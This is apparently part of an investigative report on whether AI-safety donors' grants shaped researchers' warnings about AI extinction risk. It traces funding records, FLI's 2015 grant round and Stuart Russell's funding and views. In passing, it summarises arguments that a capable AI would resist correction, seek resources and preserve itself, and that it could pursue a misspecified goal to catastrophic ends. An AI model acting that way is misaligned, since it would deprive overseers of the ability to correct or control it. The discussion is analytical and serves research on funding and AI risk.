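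Even the earlier date may be too late, because the origin claim also covers money that a researcher expected. Coefficient Giving usually investigates a complex or multi-year grant for four to six months before deciding. If Open Philanthropy worked at a similar pace in 2017, its talks with Bengio would have begun between November 2016 and March 2017. This is only an estimate based on current practice, but it shows why the timeline should include the first known contact with a funder.

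Name changes cause grants to be missed or counted twice. Open Philanthropy's list for the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms contains two grants totaling $2,637,931. It omits $2 million that Open Philanthropy recommended to the same institute under the name Mila, and the $50,000 for Steinhardt's workshop. The list therefore covers just over half of the $4,687,931 total.

The $2 million grant can also cause the opposite mistake, which is counting the same money more than once. Good Ventures lists the grant too, in almost the same words, and it appears again under Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's new name. Adding up the three lists would give a total of $6 million. Matching the recipient, amount and purpose catches most duplicates, though not all. The Survival and Flourishing Fund table has two identical rows for 2024, each for $100,000 for a hardware project by Jacob Lagerros.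 They could be two payments or one payment entered twice, and only the fund or the receiving charity could confirm which.

Two programmes' totals can include the same money even when no grant is listed twice. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* puts the second round of 2023 at $21.29 million, including $9.62 million in grants organized by Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme. Tallinn, the largest funder in both, had asked the fund to include those grants. Adding Lightspeed's own total would count that money again.

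Grant amounts can change years after an award. Good Ventures' entry for its second large grant to Russell's centre, *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*, lists $11,955,246 with a note that the amount "was updated in April 2024", but doesn't give the earlier figure. A 2022 article with a different number may have been correct when it appeared, so the ledger should record the date each page was read.

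Tracing a joint grant means working out how much each funder gave. Before the 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund named Tallinn alone as the funder. For awards that Tallinn and Moskovitz share, the finished table puts two amounts in one cell, apparently in the same order as the names. If so, the $315,000 for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, includes only $9,000 from Tallinn. Lightcone Infrastructure, which received money from Tallinn in several earlier rounds, gets $178,000 from him, a matching pledge of up to $493,000, and $3,011,000 from Moskovitz.

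Listing these awards under Tallinn in a ledger would credit him with money that came mostly from Moskovitz. Searching only Coefficient Giving's databases could miss Moskovitz's share completely. The safest approach is to give each donor a separate row and mark both rows as parts of one award. The early announcement is still worth keeping, because an applicant who read it would have expected money from Tallinn.

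### When a search finds nothing

Grant records seldom show other ways that money reaches a researcher, such as speaking fees, paid flights or conference hotel stays. If a donor funds a conference, the entry will name the organiser but not the guests. Open Philanthropy's policy was to publish only some contracts that resembled grants, which would leave out ordinary consulting work. Shares in an AI company or a safety start-up usually stay private unless the owner discloses them. These shares can create opposite incentives, since an AI company's shareholder gains from the industry's growth, while the owner of a safety business may gain from alarm.

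Rejected applications are even harder to find, and some grants involve no application. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Initiative Committee chooses recipients itself, so a grant made through it, such as Tallinn's $4 million for Mila, isn't evidence that anyone asked for the money.

Finding no record of a payment is stronger evidence that it never happened if such payments usually become public. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a researcher did or didn't take a certain kind of money. If 95 percent of such payments become public, a careful search that finds nothing reduces the chance that she took it from 50 percent to about 5 percent. If only 5 percent become public, as might be true of travel funding, the same result reduces it only to about 49 percent. These percentages are invented, but payments do differ in how likely they are to become public. A large direct grant from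 Open Philanthropy to a famous professor would probably have left a public record, while a consulting fee probably wouldn't have.

No search can establish that a researcher took no safety money. A defensible entry would read: "No grant to her, her laboratory or her university for her work appears in the databases of Coefficient Giving, Good Ventures or the Survival and Flourishing Fund, searched under these names on this date." The next step is to ask her directly about fees, travel, shares and failed applications. Her answer is only testimony, but a specific denial could damage her reputation if a contract or an old application later comes to light.

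## The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants to AI researchers

In 2015, FLI awarded grants to 37 people, including several leaders of mainstream AI research. Because they received money from the same source at the same time, looking at them as a group can help show how safety money usually affects the people who accept it, which one researcher's funding record can't.

### The conference, the letter and the gift

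In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, with three days of talks. According to its *2015 Annual Report* (2016), 79 people attended, and Jaan Tallinn, one of FLI's founders, paid for the whole event. The conference produced a list of research priorities and an open letter. The letter's signatories argued that AI had become successful enough for researchers to study how to make it "robust and beneficial" as well as more capable.

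More than 70 people had signed the letter by 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge institute that Tallinn co-founded. The early signatories included Russell, all three founders of the AI company DeepMind, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Thomas Dietterich also signed while president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main learned society. By the end of the year the letter had about 8,600 signatures.

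On 15 January FLI announced that Elon Musk, who had attended the conference and signed the letter, was giving it $10 million for research. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) quotes him as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He said he agreed with them and was therefore funding the work. By this account, the researchers had called AI safety important before he offered the money.

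The account is accurate about Musk's $10 million but omits that Tallinn had already paid for the meeting that produced the letter. Musk was already an adviser to CSER, which had helped to organise the meeting, as CSER (2015) noted when it welcomed his gift. A donor's money therefore helped bring the researchers together before they signed the letter. This doesn't show that the conference persuaded them, since those who went to Puerto Rico to discuss the dangers of AI were probably already interested in the subject.

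FLI accepted proposals from 22 January to 1 March and received about 300 applications for a total of about $100 million. In *AI grant results*, Tegmark (2015) called this response "overwhelming" given the short notice and unusual topic. The first round required only a summary of 300 to 500 words, a short budget and a CV, so a professor who was merely curious could apply in an afternoon. The number of applications is therefore weak evidence that the applicants were already worried about AI, and equally weak evidence for a critic who suspects that a billionaire's gift a few weeks earlier had changed their minds.

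FLI invited roughly the strongest quarter to send full proposals by 17 May. A review panel met in late June, and FLI announced the 37 winners on 1 July. The annual report puts the total at $7.1 million and FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* puts it at $6.5 million, while the awards on the published list add up to $6,704,830.

### How FLI judged proposals

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked reviewers to judge whether each proposal was "topical" and "impactful", according to its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015). A topical project had to aim at making AI more robust or beneficial, and work aimed only at making it more capable was ineligible. FLI gave priority to research that would help even if AI became far more capable than it was then. A near-term problem could also qualify if solving it was likely to be an important first step. Impact meant expected benefit per dollar, taking into account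 scientific merit, the chance of success, the team's qualifications and the grant's effect on careers. FLI promised confidential peer review like that used by large American science funders, and its annual report puts the number of reviewers at 16.

An applicant could meet all of these criteria without believing that AI might kill anyone. FLI didn't ask for public alarm either. Its announcement, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015), quotes FLI's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that the Terminator scenario distracted people from the real issues. So an award alone isn't evidence that the recipient feared catastrophe.

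The call does support the critics in another way. FLI told applicants that they didn't need earlier publications on the subject, because it wanted to encourage researchers to enter areas where they might not have had opportunities before. The origin claim is most likely to be false for these newcomers.

Recipients could spend project money on salaries for students, postdocs and researchers, on a professor's summer pay or release from teaching, and on equipment, travel, workshops and publishing. Universities could take at most 15 percent for overhead. The payments went through a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, so tax filings would probably not link them to Musk. FLI required finalists to list all current and pending funding for their senior staff. If those lists survive, they would be a better source for the dates of the applicants' other grants than any public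 database.

The awards ranged from $20,000 to $1.5 million, with a median of $125,000. Twelve were for less than $100,000 and seven were for $200,000. Spread over three years, the median award comes to about $42,000 a year, which would cover only part of the cost of running a professor's laboratory.

### Open Philanthropy's account

Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 to the programme and published its reasons. It regarded the competition as the first set of grants explicitly seeking "to fund mainstream academic work on the subject". Its staff read first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers. Around May, it told FLI to expect at least $1 million. It set the final amount after attending the panel's meeting, so that FLI could fund every proposal the panel considered among the strongest. Musk had limited his contribution to this round to $6 million,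 spread evenly over three years, which made it nearly impossible to spend in full on projects lasting only one or two years.

Open Philanthropy also worried that rejections might leave talented applicants "demoralized or unmotivated to do research related to AI safety in future". It openly hoped to influence what academics worked on. That falls well short of trying to influence what they believed, though someone who spends three years on a problem may well come to think it matters.

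FLI had said that a good candidate for its money would generally be a poor candidate for government or corporate funding. Open Philanthropy doubted that most of the winners would have found money elsewhere, but thought some probably would have. The availability of other funding weakened the case for the grants, but it is also evidence of those recipients' independence, because a researcher who could have taken the same project to the National Science Foundation has little reason to please an AI safety donor.

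Open Philanthropy found that deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winners. It suspected this was partly because FLI had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance, and some strong teams from leading institutions withdrew between the rounds. (In the end, 25 of the 37 awards were for $100,000 or more.) Deep learning is the technique behind today's most powerful AI systems, and Hinton and Bengio built their careers on it. The winners therefore include relatively few of the researchers most likely to be alarmed by deep learning's later progress.

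GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) is the fullest version of the account and lists ties between staff and applicants. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, had created Open Philanthropy with Good Ventures. The executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which submitted two proposals, shared a house with two GiveWell analysts, and his predecessor at MIRI had become a GiveWell analyst. Another analyst, Nick Beckstead, took part in decisions about the grant while he was a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which also submitted two proposals. One unnamed applicant was a paid adviser to Open Philanthropy. The named ties all involve people from the safety field or effective altruism, and none involves Dietterich or the other mainstream computer scientists.

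FLI also had close ties to recipients. The largest award, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a research centre on AI policy. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) explains that his Future of Humanity Institute would share the money with CSER, which one of FLI's founders had co-founded. Daniel Dewey, who was heavily involved in running the competition, was a research fellow at Bostrom's institute. The two largest project grants, $342,727 to Russell and $275,000 to Francesca Rossi of the University of Padova, went to members of FLI's scientific advisory board.

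Many qualified people in a small field know each other, so these ties don't show that the panel played favourites, but they do complicate the origin claim. Russell and Rossi were involved with FLI before the call opened, so this programme can't have introduced them to the subject. But people that close to a funder are also the most likely to have expected money before ordinary applicants heard about it.

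### Safety specialists and mainstream academics

GiveWell praised the panel for not unduly favouring either mainstream academia or the existing safety field, but didn't say which winners belonged to each group. Judging roughly by institution, the safety field received $1,918,980, or 29 percent of the listed money, through Bostrom's centre, two projects at MIRI and one at the Centre for Effective Altruism. These projects look very different from those of the academics from elsewhere in computer science.

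| Recipient | Institution | Award | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | University of Oxford | $1,500,000 | Research centre on AI policy |
| Benja Fallenstein | MIRI | $250,000 | Keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human interests |
| Owen Cotton-Barratt | Centre for Effective Altruism | $119,670 | Which AI safety work to fund first |
| Katja Grace | MIRI | $49,310 | Forecasting human-level AI |
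| Stefano Ermon | Stanford University | $250,000 | Reasoning under uncertainty with guaranteed accuracy |
| Thomas Dietterich | Oregon State University | $200,000 | Systems that notice unfamiliar situations and act cautiously |
| Manuela Veloso | Carnegie Mellon University | $200,000 | Robots that explain their actions |
| André Platzer | Carnegie Mellon University | $200,000 | Formal safety checks for cars, aircraft and robots |
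| Fuxin Li | Georgia Institute of Technology | $121,642 | Predicting when a deep network will be wrong |
| Moshe Vardi | Rice University | $69,000 | A summit on AI and jobs |

Sorting the grant recipients by employer misses some safety work. Paul Christiano is listed under Berkeley and Owain Evans under Oxford, but Christiano proposed to study how human judgement could guide powerful AI systems, and Evans proposed to study how an AI might learn human values. Bas Steunebrink of the Swiss laboratory IDSIA wanted to keep machines benevolent as their abilities surpassed ours. Anyone who counts "mainstream" recipients has to decide how to classify such people, and should decide before looking up what they said later.

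Several of the mainstream winners were extending work in their own fields. In the summaries collected in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, Platzer proposed to develop further a verification tool that engineers had already used to analyse an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Ermon's summary uses the phrase "catastrophic failures" about machines such as self-driving cars, which have to estimate whether a pedestrian will cross, though a keyword search would pick it up as an early warning. Vardi planned his summit as an alternative to what his abstract calls the "typically-alarmist and over-the-top accounts" of AI and work in the media, which suggests that the donors who funded him were not paying for alarm.

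The summaries are weak evidence of what recipients believed before they received the money, because the applicants wrote them for a funder that had just published its priorities. Steunebrink may have worried about superhuman machines for years, or he may have chosen his opening sentence to suit the call for proposals. An investigator would need something he wrote before January 2015 to tell which.

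The size of an award is also a poor guide to how much its recipient depended on it. AI Impacts, Grace's forecasting project, said when it announced its $49,310 grant that this money and $8,700 from Bostrom's institute would keep a part-time researcher employed until September 2016. Veloso received four times as much, but she was a professor and would have kept her post without it. The recipient of the smaller grant depended on it more, but was already working on the risks of advanced AI.

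### What recipients thought before 2015

Of the 37 recipients, Russell, Dietterich and Bostrom were on record as signatories of the open letter before Musk's gift became public. But the letter was a request for more research on robust AI, not a warning of catastrophe, so it can't alone show that any of them feared catastrophe before the grants. The evidence for Bostrom is much stronger because he published *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of machines that outthink us, in 2014. Etopia News (2015) credited the book with part of the surge in warnings from figures such as Musk and Stephen Hawking. The book shows that this grant didn't cause his concern, though it doesn't rule out earlier support from other safety donors.

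The best early evidence suggests that several mainstream recipients were not alarmed about AI. In 2008 AAAI set up a panel of leading researchers to consider the long-term future of AI. AAAI lists Dietterich, Veloso, Bart Selman, David Parkes and Michael Wellman among those at the panel's February 2009 meeting, and all five won FLI grants six years later. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, in which computers design ever smarter computers, and about a large-scale loss of control. They recorded a suggestion that scientists explain to the public how unlikely such outcomes were. They also thought more research on checking the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and several of the five later proposed similar work to FLI.

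The panel's summary doesn't give each member's opinion, so it doesn't show whether Veloso or Wellman dismissed the warnings at the time. It is better evidence of Selman's opinion, because he co-wrote it. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides on FLI's website, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency and had found the warnings from outside the field too alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, sentiment had changed among "a good fraction" of AI researchers. His main explanation was that machine perception had finally started to work.

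If Selman is right, the change began in about 2013 or 2014, before the FLI programme existed, and had a technical cause. His explanation is plausible, because computers did become much better at recognising images in those years. But he gave it later, he received $24,950 from the programme, and he was describing the mood of a field more than his own fear of catastrophe. The expected timetable for AI had clearly shortened by the time he applied. In 2009 he and Horvitz had written that AI scientists found progress somewhat disappointing, whereas the summary of his 2015 project refers to a belief that human-level AI would arrive within one or two decades.

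### What they said afterwards

The last grants ended on 31 August 2018, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Grants Timeline* (2015). A recipient who warned of extinction in 2023 did so almost five years after this money stopped. The warning would be good evidence for the persistence claim if the recipient had taken no other safety money in the meantime. Russell signed the 2023 extinction statement, but Open Philanthropy had been funding his Berkeley centre since 2016.

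Counting how many of the other recipients signed the 2023 statement would be less informative than it seems. A signature is firm evidence of concern, but a missing name could mean that the person disagreed, wasn't invited or dislikes open letters. Some people also signed both the 2015 letter and the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* without winning one of these grants, including Horvitz, the former Google research director Peter Norvig and DeepMind's three founders. People evidently didn't need an FLI grant to go from signing the first to signing the second, although most of these signatories had careers at AI companies, which brings different interests.

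Dietterich's later record is the most useful in the group because it doesn't fit a simple account in which money determines what researchers say. He had signed the letter, accepted $200,000 and publicly welcomed the programme. But when FLI announced the awards in July 2015, he also told Etopia News that press coverage of the danger was spreading two misleading ideas. The first was that AI would some day simply overtake human intelligence, as if intelligence were a single quantity like temperature. The second was that growing capability would be the main cause of people losing control of AI systems. He accepted that growing capability could cause this in some scenarios, but pointed out that ordinary software bugs can too, and that better protection against hackers could make a faulty program harder to stop.

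Dietterich was still objecting to the framing more than eight years later, when he criticised the wording of the AI Impacts survey led by Grace, who had won a grant in the same round as him. Neither of his objections amounts to a denial that AI could cause extinction, but he took the money and went on criticising how people in the safety field describe the danger.

Other later evidence is weaker. In the Future of Life Institute's interview *Bart Selman on the Promises and Perils of Artificial Intelligence*, Selman said he was "somewhat concerned" about how society would manage the disruption of jobs over the next five to fifteen years, which is a worry about AI but not about catastrophe. Dietterich, Russell, Selman, Vincent Conitzer and Michael Wooldridge, all 2015 recipients, also sat on the panel behind a report by AAAI (2025). Their membership shows that they remained prominent in the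 field, but it doesn't show what each of them thinks about extinction, just as the 2009 report doesn't show this for its panel.

### Why the winners alone can't settle it

Dietterich accepted safety money without adopting the donors' outlook, which refutes the claim that every recipient adopts it. Most critics make the weaker claim that the money makes researchers more likely to warn of catastrophe. Testing that would require knowing what the recipients would have said without the money.

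Nobody outside the process can compare how often winners and rejected applicants went on to warn of extinction, because the names of the rejected applicants are confidential. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of the 37 winners, or 27 percent, had done so. If 27 percent of the roughly 260 rejected applicants had too, the grants would appear to have made no difference. If only 5 percent had, the critics would have a gap to explain.

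Even with the names, a gap between winners and losers might have causes other than the money. FLI gave priority to work relevant to far more capable AI, so the people it chose may have been more worried from the start than those it turned down. All the applicants had also thought a programme on the dangers and benefits of AI was worth applying to. A researcher who thought the subject was nonsense would probably not have applied, so even a perfect comparison would not show how money affects committed sceptics.

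A better test would compare what the teams just above and just below the final funding cut-off published over the following decade, using a threshold for concern fixed in advance. The two groups were probably similar in quality and in how worried they were, but only one received the money. FLI may still have the ranking an outside researcher would need, since FLI said in its call that the review panel would rank the finalists. Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 then moved the cut-off further down the list, to projects that Open Philanthropy thought the competition was very unlikely to have funded otherwise.

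With perhaps ten teams on each side of the funding cutoff, only a large effect would be visible, and some of the rejected teams may have found other safety funding. Comparing the two groups would still be better evidence of the money's effect than any count of the winners. Because FLI promised applicants confidential review, it would have to share the ranking privately or ask the applicants for permission to release it.

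## Stuart Russell and the Center for Human-Compatible AI

Russell won the largest project grant in FLI's 2015 round, and in August 2016 Open Philanthropy paid for the launch of his own centre at Berkeley. By then he had been publishing for more than twenty years on what might follow if AI succeeded, so there is a long record of dated statements to compare with the grants. Open Philanthropy also explained in writing why it chose him.

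### From a textbook question to a public warning

Russell signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, so an earlier remark counts as concern here only if it describes machines escaping human control and killing people.

The first edition of his textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, falls short of that. He and Peter Norvig published it in 1995 with a final section called "What If We Do Succeed?". In *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book on keeping control of advanced AI, Russell recalls that this section raised the possibility of good and bad outcomes but reached no firm conclusions. But it shows that he was asking the question before Open Philanthropy, FLI and CSER existed.

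Russell traces the question to David Lodge's novel *Small World*, which he read soon after moving to Berkeley in the 1980s. In it, a young literary theorist asks a panel of famous critics what would follow if everyone agreed with them. The critics are taken aback because they had only thought about winning the argument. Russell realised that someone could ask the leaders of AI much the same thing. He recalled this decades later, but the title of the 1995 section is consistent with his account.

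The third edition went on sale in late 2009, though Russell dates it to 2010. MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013) quotes the relevant pages at length. Russell and Norvig gave a paragraph or two each to five familiar worries, such as lost jobs and misuse. They then spent three and a half pages on a sixth, under the heading "The Success of AI might mean the end of the human race". They described three ways in which an AI system could be more dangerous than ordinary software:

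- It could misread the world, as when a missile defence system wrongly detects an attack and launches a counterattack that kills billions.
- Its designers could give it the wrong goal. A system told to minimise human suffering might work out that people will always find a way to suffer, and kill everyone.
- It could learn its way into behaviour that nobody intended. They called this the most serious of the dangers and the only one unique to AI.

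The passage meets the threshold, although Russell and Norvig presented extinction as a possibility to guard against, not as something they expected. They were not simply repeating what their field believed, since the AAAI panel had reported overall scepticism about a large-scale loss of control earlier in 2009. Norvig was then Google's director of research.

Russell says he became convinced only by 2013 that superhuman AI was possibly the most important question facing humanity. He doesn't date his own alarm to 2009, when, by his account, the people worrying about it were mostly outsiders. The later date weakens his defence against critics of his funding because it puts his concern four years closer to the grants.

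Russell remembers a talk at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London, in November 2013, as the first time he tried out his ideas in public. He gave the audience, mostly retired people with no scientific training, five candidates for the biggest event in humanity's future, including everyone's death and a visit from aliens, and argued that superintelligent AI would be the biggest. His memory may be slightly off. On 19 October, MIRI had already reported that he organised a panel on AI's impacts at that year's International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence and showed slides of his own. The panel could have been about jobs, so it doesn't settle when he first spoke of extinction, but it does show that he raised the wider subject with other AI researchers before he took it to the general public.

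The first firm date for Russell's conviction is 19 April 2014, when he published an article in the Huffington Post with the physicists Max Tegmark, Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek. They used the film *Transcendence*, in which a Berkeley AI professor's uploaded mind threatens to take over the world, to argue that people should not dismiss the danger as science fiction. In the text, which the Independent carries as *Stephen Hawking*, they wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, but might also be the last. They imagined machines manipulating human leaders and developing weapons nobody can understand, and wrote that AI's long-run impact depends on "whether it can be controlled at all". Russell later wrote that from then on he was publicly committed to the view that his field might endanger his species.

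That November, Russell (2014) explained the mechanism in *Of myths and moonshine*, a reply to *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014). Lanier had argued on the website Edge that talk of an AI takeover was a mythology modelled on religion, including an end of days, and that it distracted people from the human misuse of machines. Russell wrote that when a system optimises a function of n variables but the objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be terrible.

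An invented example shows why. A factory's control system chooses a production rate r and an amount of river water w for cooling. The engineers have told it to make r as large as possible, so n is 2 and k is 1. Each unit of production needs one unit of water, and the river can supply 100 units. The system sets r to 100, which forces w to 100, and the river runs dry. Because the objective has no term for the river, even a tiny gain in production justifies taking the last of the water.

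Russell added that any sufficiently capable system would prefer to keep existing and to acquire physical and computing resources. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* quotes this comment and his remark that the main worry is "not spooky emergent consciousness" but the ability to make high-quality decisions. His argument is that people will probably specify the objective wrongly and that a capable machine will have a reason to resist correction.

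### Whose ideas they were

Russell has been open about drawing much of that argument from earlier writers. The 2009 textbook quotes I. J. Good, a British mathematician who wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". It cites Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who argued in 2008 that even a harmless-looking chess program could become dangerous. It also credits Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, with suggesting that a program built to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, might take over the Earth's resources to build more computers. It discusses a 2008 paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, on designing AI to avoid harming people. MIRI welcomed this as mainstream exposure for its work.

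The 2014 article again credits Good, along with the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. When Russell's centre opened in 2016, he said in a statement that its subject was, in Bostrom's words, "the essential task of our age" (Conn, 2016, *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*).

A citation shows that Russell had read someone's work, not that it persuaded him. He and Norvig also didn't accept all of Yudkowsky's ideas. Yudkowsky wanted an AI whose values could develop as circumstances changed. In their textbook, they ask how anyone could be sure that such a system wouldn't learn that humans think it moral to kill annoying insects, partly because insects have primitive brains, and then apply the same reasoning to humans. People who merely repeat a view don't usually look for its flaws. Similarly, in his Edge comment, Russell restated an argument from outside the mainstream in the terms AI researchers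 use for ordinary optimisation problems, so any of them could check it.

It is less clear why he went from treating the question as open in 2009 to being convinced in 2013. In the opening chapter of *Human Compatible* he dates deep learning's dramatic advances in speech, vision and translation from about 2011, though he doesn't give them as his reason. Those advances would fit Selman's explanation for the change of mood across the field, but conversations with people in the safety field would fit the dates equally well. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, spoke on his 2013 panel.

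Russell spent much of this period in France, where he held a research chair from 2012 to 2014, according to SCAI's *Stuart Russell*. The magazine article *AI and uncertainty* retells his story of going to a choir rehearsal in Paris, listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*, when it struck him that the purpose of AI was to improve the overall quality of human experience. Nobody can write that down as a fixed objective, so a machine would have to stay uncertain about what people want and keep learning it from them. His centre later built its research on this idea. If he remembers correctly, he had a remedy in mind before any safety donor paid him to look for one. But he told the story years afterwards, and it is weaker evidence of when he began to fear catastrophe than of when he thought of the remedy.

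By the time the Huffington Post article appeared, Russell also had a formal tie to the safety field. The University of Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy (2014) announced the article on 6 May and identified Russell, Hawking and Tegmark as members of CSER's advisory board. The four authors had written that little serious research on the danger was happening outside non-profit institutes, and they named four, including CSER and FLI, where Tegmark was president. The notes at the end of the Independent's version list the authors' university posts and books but not these ties. Nobody has produced evidence that Russell was paid for the board seat, but a reader in 2014 would have wanted to know he held it.

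### The grants

Money counts as direct here if it went to Berkeley or its fundraising foundation for Russell's research or his centre. It counts as indirect if another organisation received it and spent it on the centre, his book or a group he helped to found.

The first direct grant came from the Future of Life Institute, whose *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning* describes a project to help AI systems infer what people want by observing them, much as people do with one another. Open Philanthropy made the three grants that followed the proposal for a centre, the smallest of which is listed in Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* (2019). The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) records Tallinn's contribution. EA Funds, a donation platform run by effective altruists, supported research engineers twice,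 as listed in its *September 2020* (2020) and *May 2021* (2021).

| Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $342,727 | Research on learning human values |
| August 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $5,555,550 | Launch of CHAI, over five years |
| November 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $200,000 | Graduate students and postdocs, over two years |
| September 2020 | EA Funds | $75,000 | A research engineer |
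| Second half of 2020 | Jaan Tallinn | $779,000 | General support of CHAI |
| 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $11,955,246 | More research and student training, over five years |
| May 2021 | EA Funds | $48,000 | Research engineers |
| **Direct total** | | **$18,955,523** | |

Open Philanthropy supplied 93 percent of this funding. The EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* put Open Philanthropy's support at just over $17.1 million in June 2022. Open Philanthropy's three grants now total $17,710,796. If the 2022 figure covered the same three grants, the April 2024 change to the 2021 grant added about $600,000.

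Most of the indirect money for the centre went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that hires staff and buys services for university groups. Open Philanthropy said it used this route because universities often find it hard to spend money flexibly on technical and administrative help. A search for grants to the University of California would miss all five awards. The later money went to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a nonprofit that Russell helped found and that promotes research and tries to shape policy. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reported its two grants in *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025) and *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026).

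| Date | Funder | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | Open Philanthropy | BERI | $403,890 | Help for CHAI, and BERI's core staff |
| January 2019 | Open Philanthropy | BERI | $250,000 | Machine learning engineers |
| November 2019 | Open Philanthropy | BERI | $705,000 | Researchers and continued support |
| November 2019 or later | Open Philanthropy | Press Shop | $17,000 | Publicity for *Human Compatible* |
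| February 2022 | Good Ventures | BERI | $1,126,160 | A computing cluster and its administrator |
| After February 2022 | Open Philanthropy | BERI | $500,000 | Stipends, software and computing for interns |
| Published February 2025 | Future of Life Institute | IASEAI | $1,850,000 | General support |
| Published July 2026 | Future of Life Institute | IASEAI | $1,950,000 | General support |
| **Indirect total** | | | **$6,802,050** | |

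More than half of the indirect total is for IASEAI, which is an association rather than Russell's laboratory. The remaining indirect money comes to $3,002,050. That figure slightly overstates what reached CHAI, because the 2017 grant also paid BERI's own core staff. The figure excludes $100,000 in Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — General Support (2022)* (2022), because BERI also serves other university groups. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 list has no grant to CHAI or IASEAI.

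These grants pay mainly for students, engineers, computers and staff. None of the money is income for Russell, who holds an endowed chair at Berkeley. He still has something to lose if the funding stops, since a professor who has built a centre will want to keep it open.

When Open Philanthropy made the 2016 grant, it listed Russell's other research funding as roughly $340,000 from FLI, $280,000 from DARPA, the American military's research funder, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research in many fields. The grant raised safety philanthropy's share of the listed money from about 16 percent to about 77 percent. In 2019 Russell also won a fellowship from a foundation with no special interest in AI risk, for a project called "Provably Beneficial AI", according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Stuart Russell*.

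### Why Open Philanthropy chose him

Open Philanthropy wanted to build AI safety into an academic field. It thought a well-funded centre at a major university would make it easier for researchers to learn about the subject and consider a career in it, and would help establish AI safety within mainstream computer science. It chose Russell to lead the effort because he seemed more focused on the risks of advanced AI "than any comparably senior, mainstream academic of whom we are aware". It also described him as an effective communicator with a good reputation throughout the field.

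Russell's concern about AI seems to have attracted Open Philanthropy's money. His textbook had raised the possibility of human extinction seven years before the grant, and a funder can choose someone for his focus only if he already has it. If Open Philanthropy had been trying to create concern where there was none, it would have looked for one of the many eminent professors who were indifferent to the danger.

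The explanation has some weight because Open Philanthropy gave it in 2016, years before Brownell and others raised the issue of who was paying for warnings. But it isn't a neutral assessment, because funders have reasons to praise the people they choose, and Berkeley staff reviewed the text before publication. Open Philanthropy also specified that Russell was focused on the risks that concerned it most. A critic could accept all of this and still object that a donor searched the senior ranks of AI for the person closest to its own views and then gave him a much larger platform. If so, Russell could still be sincere, but he would be less representative of experts in the field.

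When Open Philanthropy made the grant, it recorded a 50 percent chance that, two years later, the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. The forecast didn't mention speeches or signatures, and the record doesn't suggest that Open Philanthropy was paying for public alarm. But the forecast relied partly on an adviser's opinion, which gave the centre a reason to care what people close to the funder thought of its research.

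Open Philanthropy's account also contains the two strongest points against Russell's independence. First, Open Philanthropy had discussed a possible grant with him "several times" before 2016, when the talks turned to a new centre. He could therefore have expected money well before the award in August 2016, though the account gives no dates for the earlier conversations. Second, Open Philanthropy understood that he would not plan to announce such a centre without substantial new funding, and it knew of no other donor likely to provide that funding soon.

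Without a safety donor's money, CHAI would not exist in anything like its actual form. Russell estimated that the centre could spend between $1.5 million and $2 million in its first year and about $7 million a year later on. Open Philanthropy's grant came to $1.1 million a year, or between 56 and 74 percent of the first-year figure. Leverhulme contributed about $150,000 a year.

Russell was also applying to the National Science Foundation for a grant of $7 million to $10 million over ten years, which would have covered much of the same annual cost. Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the result because competition was stiff and a decision was many months away. If Russell's views had depended on pleasing safety donors, he would have had little reason to seek a comparable sum from the American government.

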